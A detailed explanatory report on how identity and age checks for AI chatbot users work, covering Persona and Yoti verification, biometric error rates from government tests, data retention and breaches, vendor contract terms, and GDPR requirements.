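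The software finds the face in the document's portrait and in the selfie, computes a face template from each, and scores how alike the two are. Persona can also test whether the face looks about as old as the document implies.

Some providers also search outside records. OpenAI, for example, compares new users with sanctions lists, and Persona sells a much wider range of checks. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers found code for 269 checks, including facial recognition against watchlists and a search for bad press ("adverse media") in 14 categories. Persona replied that no customer uses all 269. Users can't tell from the screens which checks a provider has switched on.

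The provider also decides which tests a person must pass, so the same passport and face can succeed at one company and fail at another. Persona's *Configuring Selfie Verification checks* describes a setting that allows a selfie to be compared with the most recent ID even if that ID failed its own tests. A match then shows only that the selfie resembles the photo on a doubtful ID. Results can also change over time. The version history in Persona's *Selfie verifications* lists updates to the liveness software that shifted its scores and required new risk levels.

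The data accumulate as follows in a check of the kind Persona runs.

| Step | Data created | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Network address, browser and device details, link to the account | Vendor; the provider knows that a check has begun |
| Consent | Record that the user agreed | Vendor and provider |
| Document capture | Images; name, birth date, document number, portrait | Vendor; provider's staff, if the arrangement gives them access |
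| Document tests | Pass or fail for each test | Vendor and provider; the user gets hints about poor images |
| Selfie and liveness check | Images or video; liveness result | Vendor; provider's staff, if they have access |
| Face comparison | Two face templates, a score, sometimes an age comparison | Vendor; the provider gets the result |
| Screening, if any | Possible entries on lists or in the press | Vendor and provider |
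| Decision | Overall pass or fail | Vendor, provider and user |

How much an AI provider can see depends on its arrangement with the vendor. Persona's customers can normally view the selfies and the result of every test in an online dashboard. Yoti's age checks give Anthropic only a pass or a fail.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A comparison score has no natural dividing line between one person and two different people. Somebody has to pick a threshold, and the software accepts every score above it. Two error rates describe the outcome:

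- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own picture that it wrongly rejects.

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. A vendor can make either rate look good by letting the other get worse, so a buyer should ask for both at the same threshold.

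NIST requires a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether age estimation counts as biometric processing, lists other limits. The European Union's border system allows 1 false match in 2,000 and must reject fewer than 1% of genuine travellers. The FIDO Alliance, which certifies sign-in devices, asks for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 but accepts up to 5% false non-matches.

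A single threshold can produce different error rates for different groups because, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains, their scores follow different distributions. If the software tends to give older women lower scores than young men when it compares them with their own pictures, it will wrongly reject a larger share of older women. NIST considers separate thresholds for each group unworkable. It instead requires that no group's error rate be more than 25% worse than the overall rate, so if the overall false non-match rate is 0.6%, no group's may exceed 0.75%.

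These figures cover only the face comparison. For documents, NIST allows software to reject up to one in ten genuine documents and accept up to one in ten forged ones. If document and face errors are independent, a product that only just met both sets of limits would turn away 10.9% of genuine people at the first attempt (1 − 0.90 × 0.99), not counting liveness failures. Nearly all of these rejections would come from the document check.

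### Face comparison and liveness in government tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial products at a facility in Maryland, with a separate track for each step of the check. The face track of its 2025 series, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, had 1,632 volunteers and used selfies from an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The best system, from Paravision, made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people, or about one in 300,000. Ten of the 16 systems met DHS's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals, while three had false non-match rates above 50%, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

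An impostor will probably borrow a document from someone who looks similar, so DHS also compared people with similar demographics. The median system's false match rate was 11 times higher for these pairs, and only seven of the 16 systems kept it to an acceptable level. Shufti, one of the five that met all the goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. At that rate, it would stop nearly everyone who tried to use a similar person's passport.

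DHS had run an earlier round called the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. In its face track, 55% of the errors occurred when the software extracted the face from the document, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Rotated portraits were a common cause. A user whose face check fails should probably retake the document photo, right way up, before trying another selfie. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that the better systems in that round performed consistently across phones and demographic groups.

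Liveness checks gave genuine users more trouble. In the earlier round, DHS had 660 people try 21 systems and carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Active systems, which ask the user to do something such as turn their head, recognised genuine people between 41% and 94% of the time, with a median of 85%. Their error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those 46 and over. Passive systems, which only analyse the picture, did better, and the median system made no errors with genuine users, although the worst accepted only 62% of them. Two systems of each kind stopped every attack. Another system accepted 88% of the attacks that used a printout or a screen.

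At the 2025 rally, the best active system, from Identy.io, let no attack through and rejected 6% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Only two of the six active systems met DHS's 5% limit for wrongly rejected users. The rally tested these systems against presentation attacks, so a perfect score is little evidence that a system can detect injected images or synthetic faces. NIST warns that every kind of remote check is vulnerable to injection in some way, and that liveness checks make such attacks harder but don't stop them all. Persona says that a major update to its liveness software improved deepfake detection, but the update notes give no error rates.

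### Documents are the weak point

Five of the seven systems in the rally's document track missed the minimum standard for catching forgeries. Microblink's system did best, accepting 0.88% of forged documents and rejecting 3.15% of genuine ones. Incode's rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of forgeries. An anonymous entrant rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of forged ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

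Arun Vemury, the DHS adviser responsible for biometrics, offers an explanation in HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says*. He says government testers have given face recognition developers independent feedback for decades, while developers of document and liveness software have had much less. If he is right, the document figures should improve as DHS repeats the tests.

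Accuracy also depends on the kind of document. The earlier DHS round used 1,000 real and 1,000 fake American state IDs, and performance varied with the issuing state and the phone. Microblink says the 2025 rally covered more than 2,000 documents from 24 US states, though Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. These results come from American cards, so they don't measure how reliably a system judges a Kenyan passport or a Polish ID card, though OpenAI and Anthropic accept documents from many countries.

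Documents made with generative AI are a newer problem. Das and colleagues tested publicly available detection models on synthetic ID cards that were not in the models' training data. Even the best model classified more than 25% of the fakes as genuine at a setting chosen for security. For *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) printed invented ID cards with photographs of real people, photographed the cards with three devices and digitally altered some of the images. Four leading forgery detectors performed poorly on this test set. Both studies tested research models rather than vendors' products, but commercial systems also have to recognise types of forgery that were not in their training data.

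A weak document test undermines the rest of the check. If a forged document carries the applicant's own photograph, the applicant will pass both the liveness check and the face comparison. Only the document test or a comparison with the issuer's records can stop them. Das and colleagues describe OnlyFake, an underground service that sold more than 10,000 AI-generated documents at roughly $15 each before its operator pleaded guilty. If forgeries at that price get through, the check adds little to the cost of a replacement account.

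### The whole process on people's own phones

Laboratory tests of single steps can miss failures that occur when ordinary people do every step at home. The US General Services Administration studied the whole process between August 2023 and April 2024. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports that 3,991 people photographed their ID and took a selfie on their own phones for each of five commercial products. The researchers counted every rejection of a genuine person, whichever step caused it.

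| Product | Genuine people rejected | Groups outside the margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

Dingo rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants and more than 21.3% of participants in the darkest skin-tone group. The researchers found no age or gender group outside the margin for any product.

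The study's definition of fairness is lenient. A product counts as equitable if every group's rejection rate falls within a margin around the average. Marmot's margin ran from 6% to 15%, so it could reject one group more than twice as often as another and still count as equitable. Hedgehog met the definition while rejecting about half of all the people tested. The darkest skin-tone group had only 576 members, which widened the margins, and the researchers note that three more products came close to the upper limit for that group.

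The real rates may have been higher, because the analysis left out people who gave up before finishing all five products, and those people may have had the most trouble. The rates may also have been lower, because participants never learned whether they had passed and so could not try again after a failure. Anthropic, which allows several attempts, says that retaking the photo in better light or using a different ID solves most failures. The study did not measure how many impostors the products accepted.

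Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) described the results as preliminary and said a later report would analyse each step. Since then, NIST's July 2025 guidelines have set the 25% limit on differences between groups, and the DHS rally has tested newer products. The GSA figures are now old, but they cover the whole process, while the DHS tests examine each step separately.

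It is hard to say how any of this applies to ChatGPT or Claude. GSA did not say which company made which product, and Persona and Yoti were not among the six companies Nextgov found in a GSA privacy document. DHS also withholds vendors' names, and neither firm is among the successful entrants the trade press has identified. NIST requires vendors that follow its guidelines to publish their test results, so an AI provider can reasonably ask for them before signing a contract.

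### What a refusal means

As an illustration, suppose that 10,000 people take a check and 2% of them are impostors. Suppose also that the check refuses 10% of genuine people, which is close to the best result in the GSA study, and passes 5% of impostors. It would refuse 980 of the 9,800 genuine people and 190 of the 200 impostors, so about five out of six people it refused would be genuine.

The following table changes one assumption at a time.

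| Share of impostors | Genuine people refused | Impostors passed | Genuine refusals | Impostor refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 5% | 980 | 190 | 16% |
| 2% | 10% | 1% | 980 | 198 | 17% |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 196 | 190 | 49% |
| 2% | 1% | 5% | 98 | 190 | 66% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 800 | 1,900 | 70% |

Catching more impostors barely changes how far a provider can trust a refusal, because there are so few impostors to catch. Refusing fewer genuine people makes a large difference, and so does checking a group with a higher share of impostors, as in the last row. A refusal from the same software is therefore much better grounds for action when the provider checks accounts that its abuse systems have flagged than when it checks everybody.

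A pass is more informative. In the first row, the check lets through 8,820 genuine people and 10 impostors, so the share of impostors falls from one in 50 to about one in 880. This counts only impostors who pass by mistake, not people who lend out their genuine passports.

On the first row's numbers, a provider that bans people for failing the check would ban about five genuine users for every impostor. If a failed check is the only evidence, the provider can fairly do no more than withhold whatever the check protects and offer another attempt or a human review.

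### The NIST assurance levels, and the route without biometrics

NIST sorts identity checks into three assurance levels. US federal agencies must use its standard. A private AI company doesn't have to, but it can use the levels to specify what it wants from a vendor. The levels depend partly on the strength of the identity evidence. An account with a bank or phone company can count as fair evidence if the company followed formal procedures to confirm the customer's identity. Strong evidence carries a picture or other biometric of the holder and comes from an issuer that follows written procedures under regular oversight. Superior evidence also contains data with the issuer's digital signature, and the issuer must have met the holder in an attended session.

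| Level | Evidence | Biometrics | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, fair or better | Optional | Remote or in person |
| IAL2 | One superior piece, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Three routes, two of them without automated face comparison | Remote or in person |
| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | Required; the checker keeps a sample | In person, or at a kiosk that staff supervise by video |

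Under NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, a passport with a chip can count as superior evidence only if the checker verifies its digital signature. A passport that a vendor has only photographed counts as strong evidence at best. The checks that OpenAI and Anthropic describe ask for one photographed document, which is enough evidence for identity assurance level 1 (IAL1) but not for IAL2, unless the vendor adds another piece without saying so, such as the user's phone account. A selfie doesn't count as further evidence, because it only connects the person to the document.

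NIST's non-biometric route at IAL2 uses no automated face comparison. Instead, the checker can link the person to the document in one of two ways. Trained staff can compare the person's face with the portrait by eye, at a counter, over live video or later from recorded images. These staff must pass a yearly assessment, and their training should cover telling people apart from relatives and twins. The checker can instead post a code of at least six digits to an address that appears on the evidence and that an authoritative source has confirmed. A code sent within the contiguous United States is valid for up to 21 days. NIST thinks posted codes discourage large-scale fraud because they slow attackers down, but it warns that family members can intercept them.

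In most cases, the non-biometric route still involves a picture of the user. If staff compare recorded images later, NIST also requires a liveness check and a test that the physical document was present, so software analyses the face even though staff do the matching. A user who objects to face templates could accept this, but one who objects to sending any picture of their face would need to verify at a counter or with a code sent by post. Even with the code, the document usually carries a portrait.

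Users can also prove their identity with digital evidence. They unlock a smart card or digital wallet locally, for example with a PIN, and it presents signed data that the checker can verify. A passport has a chip, but the holder has no way to unlock it, so the checker has to use a face comparison, by machine or by eye, or a code sent by post.

NIST recommends that checkers offer more than one route at IAL2. But at IAL3 the checker must collect and keep a biometric sample, even if a member of staff compares the face by eye. One reason is that the sample lets a person who loses access to the account prove later that it is theirs.

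## Where ID images and face data go after the check

NIST's rules don't bind OpenAI, Anthropic or Persona when they check a chatbot user. The provider's instructions, the vendor's own limits and privacy law determine what happens to the passport photo afterwards. The companies publish only some of these terms.

### Who holds what

An identity check leaves behind the photograph of the ID, the selfie, the face templates, the details the software read from the document, and the result. For both OpenAI and Anthropic, Persona collects the images and passes on the result and sometimes other data.

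| Data | OpenAI age check | OpenAI identity check | Anthropic identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID image and selfie | Persona only | Persona; OpenAI doesn't say whether it can view them | Persona; Anthropic can view them |
| Face templates | Persona | Persona | Persona, presumably |
| Details from the ID | OpenAI gets the date of birth | OpenAI doesn't say what it gets | Anthropic's policy lists the ID number and date of birth |
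| Result | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |

OpenAI promises that it never receives the images from age checks, but it makes no such promise on its page about identity checks. In *We need to talk about org verification*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user pointed out that Persona's API lets a customer retrieve the record of a government ID check. So OpenAI could probably obtain the documents, but the thread doesn't show that it does.

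It is less clear who holds the face templates from Anthropic's checks. CyberInsider noted that the July privacy policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic, its vendor or both store biometric data, and the help page mentions only the ID and the selfie. The templates are of little use outside Persona's software, so they probably stay there.

Persona may also collect data that the user never handed over. Its *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers the checks it runs on customers' instructions, lists the user's network address and device, how long they took and whether they pasted text. For an identity check, Persona may compare a person's details with credit bureaus, utility companies, national ID registries and public social media. It says that it never tells these sources why it is checking, and that what it collects depends on the method the customer chooses. The user also authorises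 their phone company to share account and device data to prevent fraud for as long as their relationship with the provider lasts, even after the check.

Different terms apply at a few companies, including LinkedIn, where Persona is itself the controller. Under its *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026), Persona shares UK residents' data with fraud prevention agencies and warns that someone found to have committed fraud could be refused services, finance or a job. Those terms don't cover checks where Persona is only the provider's processor, as it is for Anthropic.

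The roles also determine who handles deletion requests. Persona handles them only where it is the controller and otherwise refers people to the organisation that ordered the check, so a Claude user would send the request to Anthropic.

### How long they keep it

After an age check, Persona deletes everything by default as soon as there is an outcome. A customer can have Persona keep some data longer to deal with fraud, if the user learns of this when giving consent. For identity checks, Persona destroys the face templates either when the check is complete or within three years of the person's last interaction with Persona, depending on the customer's instructions.

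That three-year limit applies to the templates. For everything else, including the picture of the passport, Persona's notice refers only to the customer's instructions, so the forum user concluded that IDs are "presumably saved indefinitely". But in correspondence that the security researcher celeste (2026) published in *the watchers, pt. 2*, Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, writes that customers may keep data for a global maximum of three years. A provider should have that limit written into its contract, because the notice doesn't extend it to ID images.

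It is also unclear when the three years start. More than 4,000 companies use Persona, according to *Wer dein Gesicht scannt, wenn du dich online verifizierst* (Vorkul, 2026), a report published by the German news site netzpolitik.org. If "last interaction with Persona" means an interaction through any of these companies, the three years for a ChatGPT check this year would start again when the same person verifies for LinkedIn next year.

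OpenAI's seven-day retention period for age-check images is longer than Persona's default, so it is probably an outer limit. OpenAI's help page gives no period for identity checks, and its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists only the factors OpenAI weighs, such as the sensitivity of the data and the risk of harm from disclosure. The best available figure is one year, which celeste cited in February 2026 as OpenAI's public position and Song confirmed.

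Even if Persona deletes the images after a year, some record of the person may remain, because OpenAI needs to know who has already verified an account or organisation to enforce its limit of one per person. OpenAI normally deletes personal data within 30 days of a user's request, but it reserves the right to keep data from banned accounts to protect its services.

Anthropic does not state how long the data is kept. In an earlier version of its help page, it said that Persona would delete the data in line with limits Anthropic had set. The August 2026 version omits that sentence and refers to "fraud prevention partners" where the earlier one named only Persona. The limits may not have changed, but users now have less information about them.

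Other companies publish exact retention periods. Cash App's *Biometric Privacy Policy* gives 14 days for the biometric data that Persona holds on its behalf, so a short, fixed period is clearly possible with Persona. Entrust keeps biometric data for at most 365 days, or less if its customer says so. Authenticating.com's *Biometric Information Retention and Destruction Policy* has separate dates for templates and photographs.

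| Check or vendor | Data | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI age check | ID image or selfie | 7 days |
| OpenAI identity check | Check data | 1 year, according to Persona's chief executive in February 2026 |
| Anthropic identity check | ID image and selfie | Anthropic sets it; no figure on its help page |
| Persona as processor, identity checks | Face templates | 3 years from last interaction |
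| Persona as controller, for partners such as LinkedIn | Face templates | 3 years from last interaction; 2 for Colorado residents |
| Cash App, through Persona | Biometric data held by Persona | 14 days |
| Entrust | Biometric data | 365 days |
| Authenticating.com, one-time checks | Face templates | 24 hours |
| Authenticating.com, one-time checks | Source photographs | 30 days |

Authenticating.com's approach makes the most sense. The face template has no further use once the software has compared the two faces, but a reviewer may need the photographs for a few weeks in case the user appeals.

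The usual argument for keeping more data is fraud detection, since a vendor can only spot a repeated face or picture if it still has the earlier one. L33tz's *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* describes a Persona test for similar selfie backgrounds that appears to compare users with one another. A provider that wants such tests has to accept longer storage, and it should be able to show that the tests catch enough fraud to justify it.

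### Subcontractors and storage locations

Persona publicly lists 17 outside companies and three of its own subsidiaries as subcontractors. Ten of the outside companies are required for every customer, including Amazon's cloud division AWS, Google Cloud, MongoDB, Snowflake and Cloudflare. Persona names only AWS, Google Cloud and MongoDB as possible processors of biometric data.

OpenAI and Anthropic are on the list too, for "Data Extraction and Analysis". Persona marks both as conditional, meaning that their involvement depends on which services a customer buys. So when someone shows a passport to an online marketplace, an OpenAI or Anthropic model may read its details without the person knowing. The list doesn't show which customers use these services. If Anthropic's own check used one, some of the data might pass through an AI company's systems, although Anthropic says it doesn't copy or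 store the images. Before signing, a business customer can ask Persona whether its checks would involve either company.

Persona says it mainly uses data centres in the United States and Germany. On its subcontractor list, Google Cloud is the only outside company with a German location, and the other nine required subcontractors have only American locations. European law restricts sending personal data to the United States, so a European provider that asks for storage in Germany should also ask what data each of those nine would still receive.

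### The exposed Persona code

On 16 February 2026 celeste and two other researchers reported that they had found the readable source code of Persona's dashboard on a public web address. They counted 2,456 files, about 53 megabytes, available through source maps, which developers use to turn the compressed code that a browser downloads back into the original code. This code revealed Persona's 269 possible checks.

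Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, gave the company's account in *Post-incident review*. An engineer had set up the site on 4 February to test a new server design and left the source maps on to make debugging easier. Persona's security team learned of the researchers' post 2 hours and 40 minutes after publication and shut the site down 24 minutes later. Harris wrote that the site held no customer data or passwords, and that any visitor's browser downloads the same code in compressed form. He also admitted that Persona had no clear policy on source maps outside its live systems and no alert for when they became public.

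The researchers had described the server as authorised under FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for vetting cloud services. Song replied that the exposed site was a new one under development, separate from the one assessors had examined. celeste accepted that this made the mistake less serious, though nobody outside Persona can confirm Song's explanation.

The dispute is mostly about what the software does with people's data, and in particular about a server called openai-watchlistdb. Public certificate records show that it had been running since November 2023, about 17 months before OpenAI introduced its ID check for developers. L33tz reported that the researchers suspected OpenAI had gone from checking users against a government list to creating a "watchlist of all users themselves". Nobody has shown that any passports or selfies leaked.

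Song denied this. He wrote that the server compares a name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, stores nothing, and contains no code for processing faces. celeste could confirm the server's age but not these claims, and noted that a server that stores data looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

Song also said that more than 99% of matches on Persona's lists of sanctioned and politically exposed people are false, and that 20 entries cause over 40% of the false matches. He said some customers use face comparison to clear people who are matched by mistake, but OpenAI does not. An OpenAI user who shares a name and birth date with someone on a sanctions list therefore needs another way to be cleared. Song also said businesses often run these list checks on people who haven't verified their identity.

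celeste had asked 18 questions and counted six answered, three partly answered and nine unanswered. Persona had not explained what makes its software label a face a "suspicious entity", what two experimental models do with selfies and IDs, or whether users learn that it may compare their faces with those of politicians. Users who want to know which of the 269 checks apply to them should ask the provider.

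### The Discord breach

Hackers accessed the government IDs of more than 70,000 people who had complied with Discord's age checks, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026). In a statement on 9 October 2025, Discord said the breach was of its contractor 5CA, not of Discord itself. It said the breach affected only people who had contacted its customer support or trust and safety teams, and also exposed network addresses or limited billing data for some of them. Persona was not involved, and its trial with Discord came months later.

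ID images can also end up with support desks, which are easy to overlook. When a check fails, people write to support and attach a copy of their passport as proof. That copy then stays in the ticket system, which the deletion rule for the main check may not cover. Most people who fail a check may be genuine, so a provider should expect many such messages.

Anthropic's staff look at the original record on Persona's platform, which can avoid a second copy if nobody asks the user to email one. Persona asks people who contact it about privacy not to send their ID. Song says Persona's staff never review individual cases for customers, which reduces the risk of a leak at Persona. The reviewers instead work for the provider or one of its contractors, so their access needs protecting.

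People can replace a stolen passport, but Vorkul points out that they can't reset their face like a password. The same article mentions a 2019 leak that exposed a million fingerprints, along with face recognition data, on the open internet. According to Vorkul, Persona has run more than a billion checks, so a serious breach there could affect customers of thousands of companies at once. Users are best protected if their data is deleted before a breach happens.

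### When a government asks for the data

A government that wants an ID image can approach either the provider or the vendor. If a court orders Persona to hand over a record it holds, Persona can't refuse on the grounds that Anthropic is the controller. Persona tells Illinois residents that it may disclose face scans where the law requires it or under a warrant or subpoena from a court with jurisdiction. Anthropic similarly allows disclosure for "valid legal processes".

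OpenAI reserves more freedom to share personal data under its Europe policy. It may also disclose the data to authorities, "industry peers" and others when it decides, in its sole discretion, that someone has violated its terms, or to prevent fraud or protect safety. It could therefore hand over data without a court order if the law allowed it.

A legal demand can also stop deletion. OpenAI may keep data for as long as a subpoena or other legal duty requires, and Persona makes the same exception to its three-year limit. Storing data in Germany gives limited protection against such demands, since American courts can order an American company to produce records it controls abroad.

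Some companies, including banks, also have to report suspicious activity to the authorities without waiting for a demand. The exposed code included forms for sending these reports to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, and FINTRAC, its Canadian counterpart. Song wrote that customers who use the forms file under their own credentials, and that Persona sends neither agency any data it processes for OpenAI. celeste couldn't verify this but called it the most important sentence in his reply, because the opposite rumour had spread widely. Song did not say whether police can obtain data about people the screening rejected, or what legal process they would need.

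Keeping pictures for only a short time protects users better than promising to resist demands for them, because a company can't hand over pictures it no longer has. A provider that keeps names to trace abusers should expect the police to ask for those names.

### What to put in the contract

Users can't find out everything from the published notices. It is up to the provider to settle much of what is missing in its contract with the vendor, and an auditor can check the same points.

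Each kind of data needs a deletion date, including backups and any copies that subcontractors hold. A reasonable starting point is to delete templates as soon as the software has made its comparison, delete images when the time for appeals runs out, and keep the result for as long as the account exists. If the provider has a reason to keep a name or document number longer, the contract should state the reason and a separate deletion date. Three years from the "last interaction" is a poor limit for a provider that wants to tell users exactly when their data will be deleted.

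The contract's ban on reuse should also cover "improvement". Persona says it uses no personal data to train AI models, but Anthropic's earlier help page allowed it to use the data "to improve their ability to prevent fraud". The current wording allows use only for verification and fraud prevention. A vendor could argue that either wording lets it tune its fraud software. The clause should say whether the vendor may use these images to adjust any software it also runs for other customers.

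The provider should get a list of the subcontractors that will handle its own users' data, which may be shorter than the public list. It should also get advance notice of any addition and a right to object. Persona lets customers subscribe to changes, but a notification alone doesn't let them refuse one. The storage region should apply to subcontractors as well as the main database.

A simple way to use audit rights is for employees to take the check with their own documents, wait until the deletion date and then try to retrieve the records through the vendor's API. If the API still returns the images, the deletion rule isn't working. Even if it doesn't, backups may still hold copies, so the auditor should also ask for the deletion logs. The audit should also cover which checks the provider has switched on and which of its staff and contractors can open a record.

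The vendor should notify the provider of a breach within about a day, since the provider may have its own legal deadline for telling regulators and users. The duty should also cover subcontractors and support firms, and exposures in which the vendor believes no personal data leaked. Persona's customers, for example, had good reason to want to hear about the source maps from Persona rather than from a blog.

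American providers should also read the terms their users accept. Under Persona's notice, US residents waive class actions against Persona, including over face scans. The waiver also covers disputes with Persona's clients if Persona could be liable. Users are unlikely to expect this in an ID check, and courts may not enforce it in every case, especially under state biometric laws such as Illinois's.

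The most effective term requires the vendor to return only an answer. For an age check, that means a yes or no without the date of birth. OpenAI currently receives either a date of birth or an age estimate. Persona already sells a service called Relay that sends the business a result such as pass or fail, then deletes all the supporting data.

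## What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to any company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR has no rule specifically about ID checks, so a check has to pass a series of general tests, and failing any one of them makes it unlawful.

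This section examines the check that Persona runs for OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the user submits a photo of an identity document and a selfie, and software compares the two faces. Both companies name an Irish subsidiary as the controller for users in the EU, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission would normally lead a cross-border investigation. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, has done more work on face recognition than the Irish one, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, issues common guidance.

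### A stated purpose and a necessary check

Article 5 requires a controller to collect data for specified, explicit purposes, and only the data necessary for those purposes. "Safety and compliance" is too broad a purpose to test, because nobody can tell whether safety requires a passport. "Stopping people we have banned for fraud from opening new accounts" is specific enough. Article 13 requires the controller to tell users the retention period, or at least how it decides on one. Anthropic's help page currently gives neither.

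The provider also needs a legal basis from the list in Article 6. Three are plausible:

- **Legal obligation.** This covers only checks that EU or national law requires. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, makes online marketplaces collect identification from professional sellers. An American export order would not count, because Article 6 recognises only European law here.
- **Contract.** In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that processing must be objectively indispensable to a main part of the contract. A chatbot can answer questions without seeing a passport, so this basis is weak.
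- **Legitimate interests.** The provider must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the user's rights must not outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as such an interest, which makes this the likeliest basis for the ID photo.

ID checks tend to fail the necessity requirement. In 2020 the Irish Data Protection Commission reprimanded the discount site Groupon for demanding a copy of an ID from people who wanted their data deleted. Groupon had not asked for ID when they opened their accounts, and it could have confirmed most requests by email.

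Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, has twice in three years changed its view of when biometrics are necessary, in cases about entry to buildings. Pérez-Llorca's *Desentrañando la Guía de Control de Presencia con Sistemas Biométricos* (2023), a law firm's note, summarised the strict position at the time, that a company could use biometrics outside the workplace only if no alternative met the need. ECIJA's *New AEPD legal report on the use of biometrics for access control* (2025) reported that the regulator had begun to accept biometric entry in some contexts, with stronger safeguards.

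On 3 December 2026, the AEPD published a new guide to processing biometric data. According to El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), the regulator no longer regards biometrics as unnecessary merely because a card or code could do the job. The controller must check, and record in writing, whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose equally well. The guide covers physical access, so it does not bind anyone who runs online checks, but the same principle of necessity applies to them.

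An AI provider following the guide would compare its face scan with specific alternatives, such as reading the chip in an ID card or having staff compare the pictures. Calling the scan "industry standard" would not be enough.

### When a face comparison counts as biometric data

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing certain sensitive data, including biometric data used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, unless an exception applies. A photograph becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that allows or confirms the identification of one person.

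A provider should assume that matching a selfie to an ID document falls under Article 9 of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board applies the article both to these one-to-one comparisons and to searches among many people, and the GDPR's preamble mentions authentication alongside identification. Some lawyers have argued that Article 9 covers only searches among many people, and Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, took that view until 2023.

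| What happens to the face | Does Article 9 apply? |
|---|---|
| Provider stores a photo of an ID or a selfie | Not by itself |
| Staff compare selfie and portrait by eye | No |
| Software estimates age and keeps no template | Probably not |
| Software tests for a live person only | Probably not |
| Software matches the selfie with the ID portrait | Yes |
| Software searches for the same face among other users | Yes, with a higher risk |

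The AEPD's decision on Yoti, the firm that checks ages for Anthropic, depended on whether Yoti used face scans to identify people. *Age verification online*, an article by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, explains that Yoti denied processing biometric data, saying it used the scans only to estimate age and to check that a document belonged to the user. The AEPD pointed out that Yoti had said, in the sign-up process and privacy notice for its Digital ID app, that the scan verified the user's identity. The app made a template and used it to recognise returning users and to match their documents. The regulator also counted it against Yoti that many users would be minors.

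Spain fined Yoti €950,000. PPC Land's *Spain fines Yoti €950,000 over biometric data and consent failures* attributes €500,000 to unlawful biometric processing, €200,000 to invalid consent to research and development, and the rest, which ICTRecht puts at €250,000, to keeping data too long. ICTRecht writes that pre-ticked boxes also invalidated the consent to face processing, while PPC Land connects the consent penalty only to research. Because the two sources disagree, it is unclear whether an unticked box would have spared Yoti the largest fine.

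Biometric Update's *Spain's AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations* reports Yoti's reply that the findings relate only to its Digital ID app, which is one of three ways to pass Anthropic's age check. The reply is fair for the selfie estimate, but the same question arises for the photo route if Yoti's software matches a face to an uploaded ID.

The case is not over. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026) reported that existing Spanish users would keep the app without updates, and that an appeal to the Audiencia Nacional, a national court, could restore it to the app stores. AVPA, the age-check industry's trade body, criticizes the ruling in Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator’s biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme*. It argues that a digital wallet protected only by a PIN can't distinguish its owner from someone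 who borrowed or extorted the PIN. AVPA's members sell age checks, but its point is valid, and its request for EDPB guidance on Article 9 and age checks is reasonable.

### Whether the user's consent is free

Legitimate interests can justify storing a passport photo, but Article 9 bans face matching unless one of its own exceptions applies. One exception covers a substantial public interest set out in European or national law, with safeguards. No such EU law exists for chatbot ID checks, so the provider is left with explicit consent.

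Consent is valid only if the person can refuse without detriment. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB says that a company cannot rely on a competitor's service to show that consent was freely given, because the choice has to exist within the company's own service. The availability of ChatGPT or an open-weight model therefore does not make a user's consent to a face scan at Claude freely given. In its guidelines on video devices, the EDPB gives the example of a building with face recognition at the door, whose operator must always offer another way in, such as a badge or key, at no extra cost.

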